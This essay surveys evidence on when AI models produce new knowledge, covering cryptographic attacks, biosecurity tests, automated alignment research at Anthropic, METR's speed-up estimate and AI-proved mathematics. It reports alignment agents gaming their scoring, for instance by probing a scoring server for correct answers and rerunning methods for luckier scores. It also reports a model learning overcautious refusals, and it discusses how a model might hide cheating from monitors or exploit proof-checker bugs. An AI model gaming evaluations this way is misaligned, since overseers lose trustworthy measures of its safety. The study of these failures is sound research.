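The two companies that announced the weaknesses on 5 December haven't said which methods are affected or how the attacks work, so outsiders can't judge how serious the weaknesses are. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week in which conflicting warnings confused even security experts and the price of Bitcoin plunged. Earlier that week, Anthropic had also published a theoretical attack on the newer standards themselves. Independent cryptographers consider that attack impractical, and the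 two companies say it is unrelated to the weaknesses they announced.

### When a discovery is also an attack

In cryptography, the same finding can be both useful research and dangerous help, but the argument about order depends on a model becoming capable of the two at different times. The symmetry that Mythos Preview found in HAWK is good research, and it prevents the adoption of a standard that is weaker than it looked. The symmetry is also the attack, with no further work needed, so there is no period when a model can do the harmful thing but not the useful one.

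Whether such a discovery does harm depends on who has it and whether anyone relies on the broken method. No one was using HAWK. Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June and published everything in July, including a program that carries out the attack. The December weaknesses are in methods that people use every day, so the companies withheld the details.

Publication turns new knowledge into a known procedure, which an attacker can follow without having to repeat the discovery. Secrecy keeps p high for a while, but probably not as high as it was before the announcement, because everyone now knows that there is something to find in the cryptography of the internet. That knowledge can affect whether a model tries at all, since Claude wouldn't work on AES while it believed that there was nothing to find.

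The two companies defend the research by saying that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time. They cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Green points out that the world is already replacing its older cryptography. He thinks there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking it, as long as AI doesn't break all the hard problems that the replacements depend on.

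Replacing the encryption also can't protect files that attackers have already copied. If someone copies an encrypted file today and a method for breaking it appears in 2030, switching to better encryption in 2027 won't protect that copy. An attacker with a store of old files can wait for somebody else to discover the method.

### New threats in biology

In 2025, OpenAI worried more about known biological threats than about new ones. The evidence from late 2026 suggests that models still don't help much in creating new threats.

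OpenAI invited two leading experts in pandemic science to use a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards. They tried to get it to reveal sensitive, non-public information about existing and new threats. They kept their requests short and open-ended to imitate a non-specialist looking for dangerous ideas. According to the passage Turner quotes, they concluded that the model "shows weakness" at this and struggles to combine known biological concepts into anything new. OpenAI has not published the specific findings because they might be dangerous.

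The same model knows a great deal of biology. It scored about 61% on SecureBio's virology troubleshooting test, where the expert baseline is 21.6%. It also did well at rebuilding published biological tools in the ReproBAIT test, reaching between 77.9% and 106.6% of the originals' performance, although an earlier model's high score on one of those tasks came from something close to cheating. So in biology the gap between knowing what experts know and going beyond it looks wide, which fits a premise of the argument about order.

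However, a pilot exercise with two experts is weak evidence, and the way they put their questions matters. On AES, Claude first answered that there was nothing to find, and it produced something better only after a person insisted. A model that disappoints a user who makes vague requests might do more for one who pushes it or already has part of an idea.

In *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* (2025), Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposes that models may come to reveal new threats in stages. At first, a model can't reason correctly about an unpublished threat even when an expert who knows about it guides the model. Then it can, but only with that expert's guidance. Later models might reveal the threat to experts who had never heard of it, and eventually to people with no training.

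By this scheme, OpenAI's two experts tested for something close to the last stage, since they were imitating a person without specialist knowledge. Astra's weakness there doesn't show whether it could help a trained biologist who was already looking in the right direction. The ability to do that would be a much earlier warning sign, but it would also be much more awkward to test, because the testers would have to know of a real, unpublished threat.

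The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes two dangers, much as Sandbrink distinguishes wider access from greater capability. AI can lower barriers, so that more people can use existing methods, and it can raise the ceiling of harm, so that even the most skilled groups can do more damage than before.

The two kinds of danger only partly match the split between known and new methods. The Forum counts better optimisation and faster engineering among the things that could raise the ceiling. A skilled group might get both from a model that keeps applying familiar techniques, so the ceiling could rise somewhat without any new science. Non-experts might also have agents build new biological tools for them that they don't understand.

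### Who needs novelty

Whether attackers need something new depends on how much choice they have. The table lists the main cases, and its last column gives the reason for each.

| Attacker and target | Needs something new? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A criminal who will take any victim | Rarely | Somebody is always late with a repair or careless with a password |
| A spy who wants several ordinary organisations | Not usually | The 2025 campaign got into a handful of about 30 with standard tools |
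| Anyone who wants one hardened, up-to-date system | Often | Its owners have repaired the known flaws, though a stolen password may still work |
| Anyone who wants to break well-chosen encryption directly | Yes | Known methods are too slow by a factor of billions |
| A novice who wants to use a known pathogen | No | The obstacles are practical skill, materials and screening |
| A state or expert group that wants a worse weapon than any in existence | Yes | Nobody has the method yet |

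The first two rows probably cover most attacks on computers, and for these, known methods are usually enough. They are not enough against the best-defended targets, which include some of the most valuable ones. An attacker with a fixed target can sometimes avoid needing a new method by attacking a careless third party that the target trusts. The ShinyHunters affiliates did this when they broke into one software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

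The premise is even stronger in biology. A known pathogen can remain dangerous for decades. Vaccines and treatments help against some pathogens, and screening makes the materials harder to get, but these defences mostly hinder a known attack, whereas a software repair makes one useless. A malicious novice therefore has little reason to want a new threat, and would find it harder to produce than an old one.

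Models are best at finding new attacks in software, which is also where attackers need them most. The likely reason is that software can be changed and tested quickly. Defenders can change it to block known attacks, which pushes attackers towards new ones, and a model can try thousands of ideas and keep the few that work. Biology is slow to change and to test. Old threats remain effective, and testing a model's new idea about a pathogen takes weeks of laboratory work.

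## How much of useful research is routine work?

The argument about order assumes that useful research on hard problems has to go beyond what any expert knows. Jan Leike took the opposite view in 2022, when he worked on alignment at OpenAI. He argued that humans might never solve the whole alignment problem by themselves, so they should first pursue the more modest goal of building an AI system that speeds up alignment research and that people can trust to do it. The system would have to be more capable than the models of 2022, but it wouldn't have to be smarter than the best human experts.

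Leike thought such a system would help because alignment research was short of people. He and his colleagues had more promising projects than researchers to pursue them, and software can work faster than a person and do many things at once. He also found it a lot easier to recognize a promising idea than to come up with one, so he imagined asking a model for a hundred ideas, or a million, and keeping the best.

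A year later this was OpenAI's official plan, and the company gave itself four years to carry it out, as Leike discusses in the AXRP podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023).

The plan depends on people choosing well among the ideas. Suppose a model writes 1,000 proposals, of which ten are good. Reviewers who approve nine of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones end up with nine good proposals and about 50 bad ones. If they approve only 0.1% of the bad ones, they end up with just one bad proposal alongside the nine good ones. Leike accepted that reviewers need to avoid approving bad proposals, but he thought they could miss good ones without much harm, because the model can always write more. Critics answered that a system built to write proposals people approve of may simply become good at fooling them.

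That objection matters less for routine research, which applies or combines existing methods. Reviewing literature, writing code, and running and tuning experiments are routine in this sense, and other people can usually check the results. If routine research produces much of the new knowledge people want, a model could be very useful without passing the frontier.

### New knowledge from old papers

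In 1986, Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, proposed a new treatment for Raynaud's disease without seeing a patient or running an experiment. In people with Raynaud's, cold makes the small blood vessels of the fingers and toes narrow so sharply that little blood gets through.

Swanson's reasoning joined two sets of published papers:

1. Papers on Raynaud's reported that patients tended to have thick blood, vessels that narrowed too readily, and platelets (the cell fragments that form clots) that clumped together too easily.
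2. Papers on diet reported that fish oil made blood thinner, vessels less inclined to narrow and platelets less inclined to clump.
3. So fish oil might help people with Raynaud's.

Researchers writing about fish oil and those writing about Raynaud's hardly ever cited each other, and nobody seems to have published the connection before Swanson, who called such connections "undiscovered public knowledge". A small controlled trial published in 1989 found that fish oil delayed attacks in patients who had Raynaud's on its own, but not in those whose Raynaud's was caused by another disease.

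The idea was new, but each fact behind it was already in print. On the skill scale used earlier, a reader at 75 in both subjects could have found the connection, even though specialists at 90 in one of them had missed it. Swanson, unlike those specialists, had a reason to read both sets of papers.

A model can read far more than Swanson could. If medicine has 10,000 topics, there are about 50 million pairs of topics (10,000 × 9,999 / 2), and a model could in principle look for a link between the topics in every pair. But most such links aren't useful, and doctors can't run 50 million trials. The model would produce a very long list of candidates, and progress would depend on how many of them people could test. Swanson's example is famous because it worked, so we can't use it to estimate how often the method works.

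### Nine agents and a weak teacher

Testing ideas takes much less time and equipment in AI research, where an experiment may need only a graphics processor and half an hour. Wen, Qiu and colleagues took advantage of this in April 2026 when they gave a team of AI agents at Anthropic an open alignment problem (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*).

The problem is called weak-to-strong supervision. People may one day have to train AI systems that know more than they do, using feedback that is often wrong. Nobody can test this directly yet, so researchers use a small model in place of the people and a larger one in place of the superhuman system.

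In this study, a small model acted as the teacher and judged which of two chatbot replies was better, making many mistakes. The agents had to train a larger model, the student, to make the same kind of judgement without seeing the correct answers. They could use the teacher's judgements and whatever the student had already learned. A separate server compared the student's answers with the correct ones and returned a score.

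The score is called performance gap recovered, or PGR. Let W be the weak teacher's accuracy, S the accuracy of the student trained in this way, and C the accuracy the same student reaches when it learns from correct answers. Then

PGR = (S − W) / (C − W)

As a hypothetical example, if the teacher is right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct answers would be right 80% of the time, a student trained on the teacher's answers that reaches 65% has a PGR of 0.25. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means the teacher's mistakes did no harm.

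Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a PGR of 0.23 at best. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then took over, each with its own workspace, the researchers' code for the earlier methods, and access to a shared forum for results. The agents decided which experiments to run, ran them and used the results to choose the next ones, and after five days they had reached a PGR of 0.97.

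The agents worked a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour. If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, they spent 112 hours on the problem, about a seventh of the agents' total. Because the agents worked so many more hours, the comparison doesn't show that an hour of an agent's work is worth more than an hour of a researcher's. It does support Leike's point about hours, since few laboratories could find 800 hours of researcher time in a week.

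Most of the agents' methods were simple. One trained the student first on the examples the teacher was most confident about, then more gently on all of them, and reached a PGR of 0.68. A stranger one used the student's internal grouping of similar examples to keep those whose labels agreed with their neighbours' (PGR 0.75). Wen and colleagues call this idea "alien", although its parts are standard statistical tools. They had expected several of the successful directions to fail. They also say that they spent far less time understanding and checking the agents' methods than they would have needed to invent them, as Leike had predicted.

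#### What the people did

People chose the problem, the data and the measure of success before the agents started. They also gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as looking inside the student model or giving some examples more weight. Without these hints, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), they still reached almost three times the human score. More detailed instructions, which prescribed a fixed sequence of steps, made things worse, and the agents no longer ran quick, small tests before committing to a large experiment.

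People also had to catch the agents cheating. One agent noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and had the student choose that answer. Others were supposed to train a student to judge whether computer code worked, but they ran the code to find out. Some agents extracted correct answers from the scoring server by changing a single answer and seeing whether the score rose. Wen and colleagues hadn't predicted any of these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught.

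#### Outside the original task

A method that works on one set of data may depend on a quirk of that data. To test for this, Wen and colleagues took two of the agents' methods for judging chatbot replies and used them to judge mathematical answers and computer code. They allowed themselves to adjust the settings but not the methods.

The best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, and Anthropic notes that even the lower score was twice the human baseline. The other method scored 0.75 on maths, but on code the student performed worse than its teacher. So the agents had found at least one method of some general value, but nobody could have predicted from the original scores how well each would transfer.

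The researchers then took a method that had scored 0.78 in the original experiment and tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, using the systems Anthropic uses to train its commercial models. It improved Sonnet 4's results by half a point, which was within the noise. The method relies on the strong model already having fairly clear preferences between replies, and Sonnet 4's were too weak to correct the teacher's mistakes. Wen and colleagues suspect that they measured those preferences badly, because they made the model answer "A" or "B" without letting it reason first.

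The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* says that the results "vanished in production", which is a bit strong, since only one idea was tried there. But the failure still counts against the study, because an alignment method is useful mainly if it works on the models people use, and the agents had spent their 800 hours on two small models.

### Ten alignment failures

Four months later, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents a broader job in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They picked ten kinds of bad behaviour that already had public tests, including deception, inventing facts, leaking private information and sycophancy (agreeing with users even when the users are wrong). For each one, they chose a small open model that showed the behaviour and asked the agents to train it out.

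Each run began with four agents searching the literature and writing a shared survey of existing methods. Five more agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the survey and the other agents' results, proposed a method, wrote a short paper explaining it, and trained the model for about half an hour on one GPU. It then received its score and started again.

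The agents weren't allowed to copy good behaviour from a stronger model or use any of the test questions. Another model read their code before each experiment to enforce this. The agents also had to write the short paper before they saw the result, so they couldn't make up a reason for a lucky success.

The score for each test was the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score that the method closed. Chen and colleagues combined the three to five tests for each behaviour with a geometric mean, which multiplies n numbers and takes the nth root. This punishes a method that neglects one test. If a method closes 90%, 90% and 1% of the gap on three tests, the ordinary average is about 60%, but the geometric mean is

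(0.9 × 0.9 × 0.01)^(1/3) ≈ 20%

The agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap on each of the ten behaviours, according to Anthropic. For every behaviour, the top method also beat the untrained model on a further test that the agents had never seen, and the chosen methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The methods also mostly worked in conversations where another model played a user and invented new situations to provoke the bad behaviour.

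#### The comparison with researchers

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people to propose methods. These participants had worked in AI safety research for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten behaviours. They had up to eight hours for each idea and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the behaviours.

The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven behaviours, after an average of 6.4 hours. That average includes behaviours for which every human idea either didn't help or damaged the model's other abilities. On the four behaviours where at least one human idea succeeded, the agents needed an average of 8.6 hours.

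But the people submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents could try something, watch it fail and fix it. Few researchers would expect their first attempt to be their best, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

The agents' winning score is also the best of roughly 150, and luck tends to inflate the best of many noisy scores. If all 150 methods were equally good and each score had a typical random error of 3 points (an illustrative figure), the highest score would be about 8 points too high on average. The methods did pass tests that the agents had never seen, which partly protects against this problem.

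The difference in cost is harder to dispute. The researchers earned $150 an hour, so an untested proposal that took the full eight hours cost $1,200. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, not counting the graphics processors, and produced about 150 tested ideas.

#### Good measures came from people

The agents' success depended heavily on which tests they had to pass. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues scored a team on a single test of whether a model follows malicious instructions hidden in its input, and the team closed 71% of the gap. The same method closed 2% of the gap on one related test and made the model worse on another.

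The same thing happened at a larger scale when twelve agents spent a week reducing ten kinds of harmful behaviour in a model with 32 billion parameters, many times the size of the others. Their highest-scoring version got 48 points, but it had learned to refuse harmless requests. Chen and colleagues had foreseen this and installed a check, which rejected that version. The best version that passed the check got fewer than 22 points.

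The check on the models' general abilities was much looser and could miss a drop of around 10 points. For all ten behaviours, the winning methods made models somewhat worse at following precise instructions. Each drop was small enough to be due to chance, but chance probably doesn't explain a drop in all ten cases.

### How original were the ideas?

The agents wrote up 1,601 methods, most of which followed the literature closely. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods used one published technique, in which the model learns from answers it gave when nobody was pressing it to agree. For power seeking, 95% used another well-known technique, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. On two of the behaviours, the agents switched to a different standard technique once it began to score higher.

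The human ideas were no more original than the agents'. Chen and colleagues had AI judges search the literature and rate how surprising each idea was on a scale from 1 to 100, where most solid, publishable work falls between 41 and 60. For sycophancy, the best human idea scored 36 and the agents' winning method scored 39. For power seeking, the scores were 41 and 42. AI judges may not be very good at recognising originality, but the researchers' and agents' best ideas for reducing deception were also much the same at their core. Both trained the model to give the same answer under pressure as it does without it.

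This is the most direct evidence against the premise. The agents didn't need better ideas than the experts to get better results. Both groups drew on the same published methods, but the agents got to try out their ideas.

#### Does the literature matter?

If the agents were mostly applying known methods, they should do worse without access to those methods. Chen and colleagues removed parts of the setup one at a time and compared the best sycophancy score each version reached after 150 methods.

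| What the agents had | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Literature survey, internet and shared forum | 23.3% |
| Literature survey and forum, no internet | 29.4% |
| Forum only | 20.7% |
| Literature survey and internet, no forum | 17.1% |

Agents without internet access scored 29.4% with a literature survey and 20.7% without one. This large drop may be due to chance, because each figure comes from a single run, and Chen and colleagues found that repeating the same setup changed the score by more than this. The full setup also scored lower than the one without internet access, which suggests that chance had a large effect. Even without a survey, an agent still has a good deal of knowledge of the literature from its training.

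Experiments that restricted which techniques the agents could use give stronger evidence. When the agents could only train the model to imitate example answers, they never closed more than 6% of the sycophancy gap, however freely they chose the examples. With one more standard technique, which uses a frozen copy of the model as a teacher, they closed 18.7%. With no restrictions, they closed 26.4% by the end of the run. These were also single runs, but the differences are much larger. The results seem to have depended more on which known techniques the agents could use than on how ingeniously they used them.

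#### Forcing the agents to be original

Chen and colleagues also ran the experiment with a rule that an AI judge had to find a method surprising before the agents could try it. The rule raised the winning methods' surprise scores from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. The more original methods did at least as well as the ordinary ones on the tests the agents were trying to pass.

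The results in open-ended conversations were mixed. The novel method for reducing power seeking made the model far safer than the ordinary method did, but the novel method for reducing sycophancy did worse than the ordinary one and barely better than no training. Two behaviours are too few to tell whether novel methods usually work better, but models can evidently be more original than they are by default if people reject their obvious proposals.

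Human direction made no measurable difference. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from one of the researchers' ideas and compared them with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and the two sets did about equally well. In another experiment, they gave five agents five different human ideas. These agents began with a wider range of methods, but after about 20 attempts they had converged as much as the other agents. In the April study, by contrast, different starting points helped a lot. The newer agents began with a literature survey and ran on a better model, and either change might explain the different result.

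### A weaker model trains a stronger one

Leike's plan depends on AI helping to align more capable successors. Chen and colleagues made a first attempt at this by asking Claude Sonnet 5 to train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had received some training in good behaviour but had not gone through most of what Anthropic normally does before a release. Sonnet 5 could write or select training examples but couldn't change the training method. It had to improve all ten behaviours together without making any of them significantly worse.

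Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of examples in about 60 hours. The best set had only about 2,400 examples, made from simple templates and public data, and it closed 65% of the gap between the early version's score and a perfect score. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full training, closed 72%.

The result is striking because it concerns a commercial model of the kind on which the April method had failed. But Sonnet 5 was only slightly weaker than the model it trained, scoring 156 against 158 on a general capability index, so the experiment is very different from people supervising a superhuman system. Sonnet 5 also directly targeted the ten behaviours that Chen and colleagues used to measure success. Anthropic's full training has to prepare a model for everything its users might do, and some of that effort doesn't show up in a score for these ten. Chen and colleagues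 warn that the finding doesn't apply to alignment as a whole.

### What routine help adds up to

The two studies show what agents can do with a well-chosen problem. METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 to find out how much AI helps across a whole company, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the change. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

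On a simple reading, that means AI help now adds about 0.8 of a year's progress, at the old pace, to every year. If the pace has doubled from 1 to 2, the acceleration is 1, and 80% of that is 0.8. The other 0.2 comes from elsewhere, such as more staff or better organisation.

Both numbers are uncertain. METR's estimate of the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the test scores, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. At 1.4, AI help would add only about 0.3 of a year's progress. Outsiders can't properly check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help competitors.

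Most of this help appears to be routine. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training models entirely on its own. Researchers did see early signs that it soon might. If that is right, a company can roughly double its pace while people still supply the most important ideas.

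Programming is probably a large part of the routine work in research. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff added eight times as much code per day to the company's software as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that programming agents alone must have more than doubled what each researcher gets done, if the code is as good and as concise as it used to be. Others at METR disagree.

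The answer depends heavily on how much of a researcher's time goes to programming. Suppose programming takes half the time and becomes eight times faster, while everything else stays the same. A project then takes 0.5 + 0.5/8 ≈ 56% of the old time, which makes it about 1.8 times faster. If programming takes 80% of the time, the project becomes about 3.3 times faster. Faster programming may also change what researchers choose to do, since an experiment that used to be too much trouble may now be worth running.

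METR's figure is about making models more capable, so it can't show whether alignment research has sped up as much. METR planned to examine how Anthropic divided its computing power between the two kinds of research, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment before METR reached a conclusion.

Leike anticipated this problem in 2022. Most of the hours in experimental alignment research go to the same tasks as in other AI research, so a model that can help with one can help with the other. He expected that AI research would already be on its way to automation by the time AI contributed significantly to alignment. He didn't think alignment researchers would make the problem worse by building such tools, because he expected others to build them anyway.

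### Problems without a score

These results are strong evidence against the premise that useful research has to go beyond what any expert knows. The findings have to be new, but the work that leads to them can consist of trying known techniques in more combinations than people have time for. A model about as good as a competent researcher can do such work. A much weaker model may also be useful if its attempts cost little to run and a test can reject the bad ones.

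Models have gone further in mathematics, where they have proved things that no expert could. The alignment studies are more relevant to the premise because their agents got results that people wanted without doing anything as impressive.

It is unclear how much research is like this. Wen and colleagues chose weak-to-strong supervision partly because success can be measured with a single number, and Anthropic says that most alignment problems aren't as neat. The company doesn't regard the April result as a sign that its models are general-purpose alignment scientists. Chen and colleagues say that their findings may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

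Even where people can measure success, someone has to build the measure. Wen and colleagues expect building these measures to become the main bottleneck in alignment research as agents take over proposing and testing ideas. They hope that giving agents the well-defined problems will free people to work on vaguer and riskier ones. If so, routine help could indirectly speed up the rest of alignment research.

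Chen and colleagues are most concerned about failures for which no test exists. A kind of misbehaviour may be too new for anyone to have written a test, or too rare and harmless in today's models to seem worth testing for, and then become dangerous in a more capable model. Without a test, the agents would have nothing to improve. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model on the history of earlier failures to predict which ones the next generation will have, but nobody has shown that this works.

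Their agents also cheated very little. A monitor caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts (2.4%), and in most of these an agent was rerunning the same method in the hope of a luckier score. The agents often described the cheating in their written reasoning, which made it easy to catch. A model that tried harder to hide its cheating could manipulate the results people use to judge whether its successor is safe.

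Slow testing may also be a problem. The agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour to test. Some failures may appear only after a model has worked by itself for days, and testing a remedy for those would take many long runs. Chen and colleagues expect alignment research to continue, but they worry that it will improve more slowly than the models' capabilities, for which feedback is easier to get.

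## In which fields have models produced new knowledge?

The alignment agents' results were new, although most of their methods came from the literature. Mathematics is a harder test of the premise that models go beyond expert knowledge only late, because mathematicians keep lists of unsolved problems. A model that solves one has gone beyond expert knowledge, at least on that question.

### Points in the plane

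In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart among n points on a flat surface. A straight row gives n − 1 pairs and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős found a way of scaling the grid that does slightly better, and he conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, meaning that none could exceed n^(1+δ) pairs for any fixed δ above zero once n was large enough.

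In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had proved Erdős wrong by finding arrangements that reach n^(1+δ) for infinitely many values of n. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that δ can be 0.014. OpenAI had been testing the model, a general-purpose one, on a collection of Erdős's problems. This was the first time AI had solved a prominent open problem by itself. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper to explain it.

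The main tools in the proof come from algebraic number theory and were already well known to specialists there, but their relevance to points in the plane was a surprise. Like Swanson's idea about fish oil, the discovery combines known parts, though these were much harder to fit together. In the companion paper, the mathematician Thomas Bloom gives "a moderated yes" to the question of whether people now understand this kind of geometry better. Another mathematician, Arul Shankar, thinks the result shows that models can have "original ingenious ideas".

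### A construction nobody had seen

The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is harder to describe as recombination. You can picture the conjecture with many clocks and a list of rules such as "clock B is three hours ahead of clock A". If all the rules agree with each other, you can satisfy them by setting one clock and using the rules to set the rest. But if 1% of the rules are wrong and you don't know which, following any chain of rules may lead you to set a clock wrongly.

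Subhash Khot conjectured that, if the clocks in this puzzle have enough positions, it is NP-hard to tell a list where some setting of the clocks satisfies 99% of the rules from one where no setting satisfies even 1%. NP-hard means at least as hard as thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method. He conjectured the same for any other pair of percentages, however close to 100% and 0%.

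The conjecture matters because it would limit how closely fast methods can approximate the best solution to many problems. Suppose a teacher wants to split a class into two groups so that as many quarrelling pairs as possible are separated. A fast method from the 1990s always separates at least 87.8% of the best possible number. If the conjecture is true, guaranteeing any higher percentage is NP-hard.

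OpenAI released a proof on 6 October 2026, among 372 mathematical results from an unreleased model. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years, started reading it that night. In *The Mathocalypse*, her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), quotes text messages in which she describes "a completely new bizarre code" with a strange recursive construction. A code here is a way of writing information with enough repetition that spot checks reveal errors. This one was neither of the codes she would have expected, and she still suspects that a more natural proof exists. The proof uses a new method, which is the highest grade on the scale of novelty.

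She thought the paper was poorly written. It cited earlier work without explaining why it applied, and she couldn't read it without help from AI. Hardly anyone had understood any of the 372 proofs when they came out. Experts could still be fairly sure this one was correct, because OpenAI had also written it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

The people who obtained these results did little of the work. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computing effort per published result at about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The average would be higher if it included problems the model failed to solve.

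According to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026), three computer scientists who had heard rumours of the AI proof rushed to publish a milestone of their own.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann's hypothesis of 1859 concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Primes get rarer as numbers grow, and near a large number x about one integer in ln x is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Adding up these chances for every number up to a million gives an estimate of about 78,630 primes. The true count is 78,498, about 130 fewer. The hypothesis implies that the error for numbers up to n never gets much bigger than the square root of n.

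Riemann stated it in terms of the zeros of a certain function, the points where the function equals zero. He thought that all the zeros that matter lie on one line. In 2026, models closed in on the proof within a few months:

- In August, a research version of Claude tried to prove the hypothesis and failed. But Anthropic reports that on the way it raised the share of zeros known to obey the hypothesis from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%.
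- By October, AI had proved that no zero is further than 3/8 from the line. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) notes that human experts had worked through this proof, unlike other recent ones by AI.
- On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a full proof that he had found with Claude.

The October result is much weaker than the full hypothesis. There are about 1.8 × 10²² primes below 10²⁴. Ignoring some smaller factors, the October result limits the error in the estimate of that count to about 10²¹, and the full hypothesis limits it to about 10¹².

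Alpöge released 17.4 million lines of Lean and no readable paper. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that a group of independent mathematicians announced the next day that several proof-checking programs had accepted every step. Alpöge also tried to produce a version for people to read. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that this version ran past 250,000 pages and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

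A proof-checker establishes only that a proof's steps are valid. Experts also have to confirm that the statement in Lean is the one they care about, as Yates (2026) points out in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*. Fortunately, the statement is short even when the proof is enormous.

Lean has had bugs, some of which once allowed proofs that 0 = 1. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) writes that a sufficiently motivated AI could exploit such flaws to "prove" something false, though he saw no sign that this was happening. Using several checkers makes it less likely that a bug in one would let a false proof through. When Aaronson wrote, people had retracted several AI results that came without a Lean proof, but none that came with one.

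Three days later, Anthropic published a proof of another famous conjecture, and OpenAI published its own proof later the same day. In the late 1970s, Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent of a square table of numbers is fundamentally harder to compute than the determinant, even though their formulas are almost the same. The two proofs reach slightly different bounds on how much harder it is (Aaronson, 2026, *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*). Two companies' models could evidently do this kind of work, so the autumn's results weren't a fluke of one system.

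### Repeating a proof can take longer than finding one

Models were also repeating known mathematics on a very large scale. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s, but nobody had a complete version of the proof that a computer could check. Anthropic published one in September 2026, which dozens of agents working under one researcher had written in 11 days. In October the company Axiom Math did the same for the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the basic building blocks of symmetry. The human proof fills about 15,000 pages. Dozens of agents spent 24 days on the computer-checkable version and found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

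These projects involved more than copying, because mathematicians leave out steps that any specialist could supply, much as laboratory protocols leave out what experienced people pass on by word of mouth. The agents had to fill in those steps, but they worked throughout from an existing proof that showed roughly how the argument went.

| 2026 | What AI did | Already proved by people? | Who or what checked it |
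|---|---|---|---|
| May | Disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture | No | Outside mathematicians |
| September | Wrote a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem | Yes | Proof-checking software |
| September | Proved that the Navier-Stokes equations can break down | No | Lean |
| October | Proved the Unique Games Conjecture | No | Lean |
| October | Proved the local smoothing conjecture, about how sharply waves can focus | No | Lean |
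| October | Wrote a computer-checkable classification of finite simple groups | Yes | Proof-checking software |
| November | Proved the Riemann hypothesis | No | Several proof-checkers for Lean |
| December | Settled the invariant subspace problem, about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces | No | Anthropic's researchers and proof-checking software |

The order in the table fits poorly with the premise that models reach existing expertise before they surpass it. A model settled Erdős's question four months before any model had worked through the full proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The typical new result in OpenAI's October release took hours of computing, while repeating the classification took dozens of agents more than three weeks. The size of a proof seems to explain this better than its novelty does. For example, the counterexample that settled the invariant subspace problem fits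 in a five-page paper.

Models could prove textbook theorems before they could settle open problems, so the premise that known work comes first probably holds for tasks of similar size. But a model can do something experts can't before it can repeat everything they have done.

It isn't always clear how much of the novelty came from the model. The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids move. In September, OpenAI's model proved that under these equations a fluid's speed can sometimes become infinite, which can't happen in nature. Scientific American reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster accused OpenAI of taking up the problem after it learned that he and Alpöge were using a particular method on a related one. OpenAI denies this. Lean can confirm that the proof is correct but not where the idea came from, and a model needs less originality to carry out somebody else's idea than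 to think of it.

### The laboratory is slower

Nothing in biology yet compares with these results. OpenAI gives the reason in *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026): people can often evaluate ideas in mathematics or physics without experiments, but biologists have to run them, which takes time and money.

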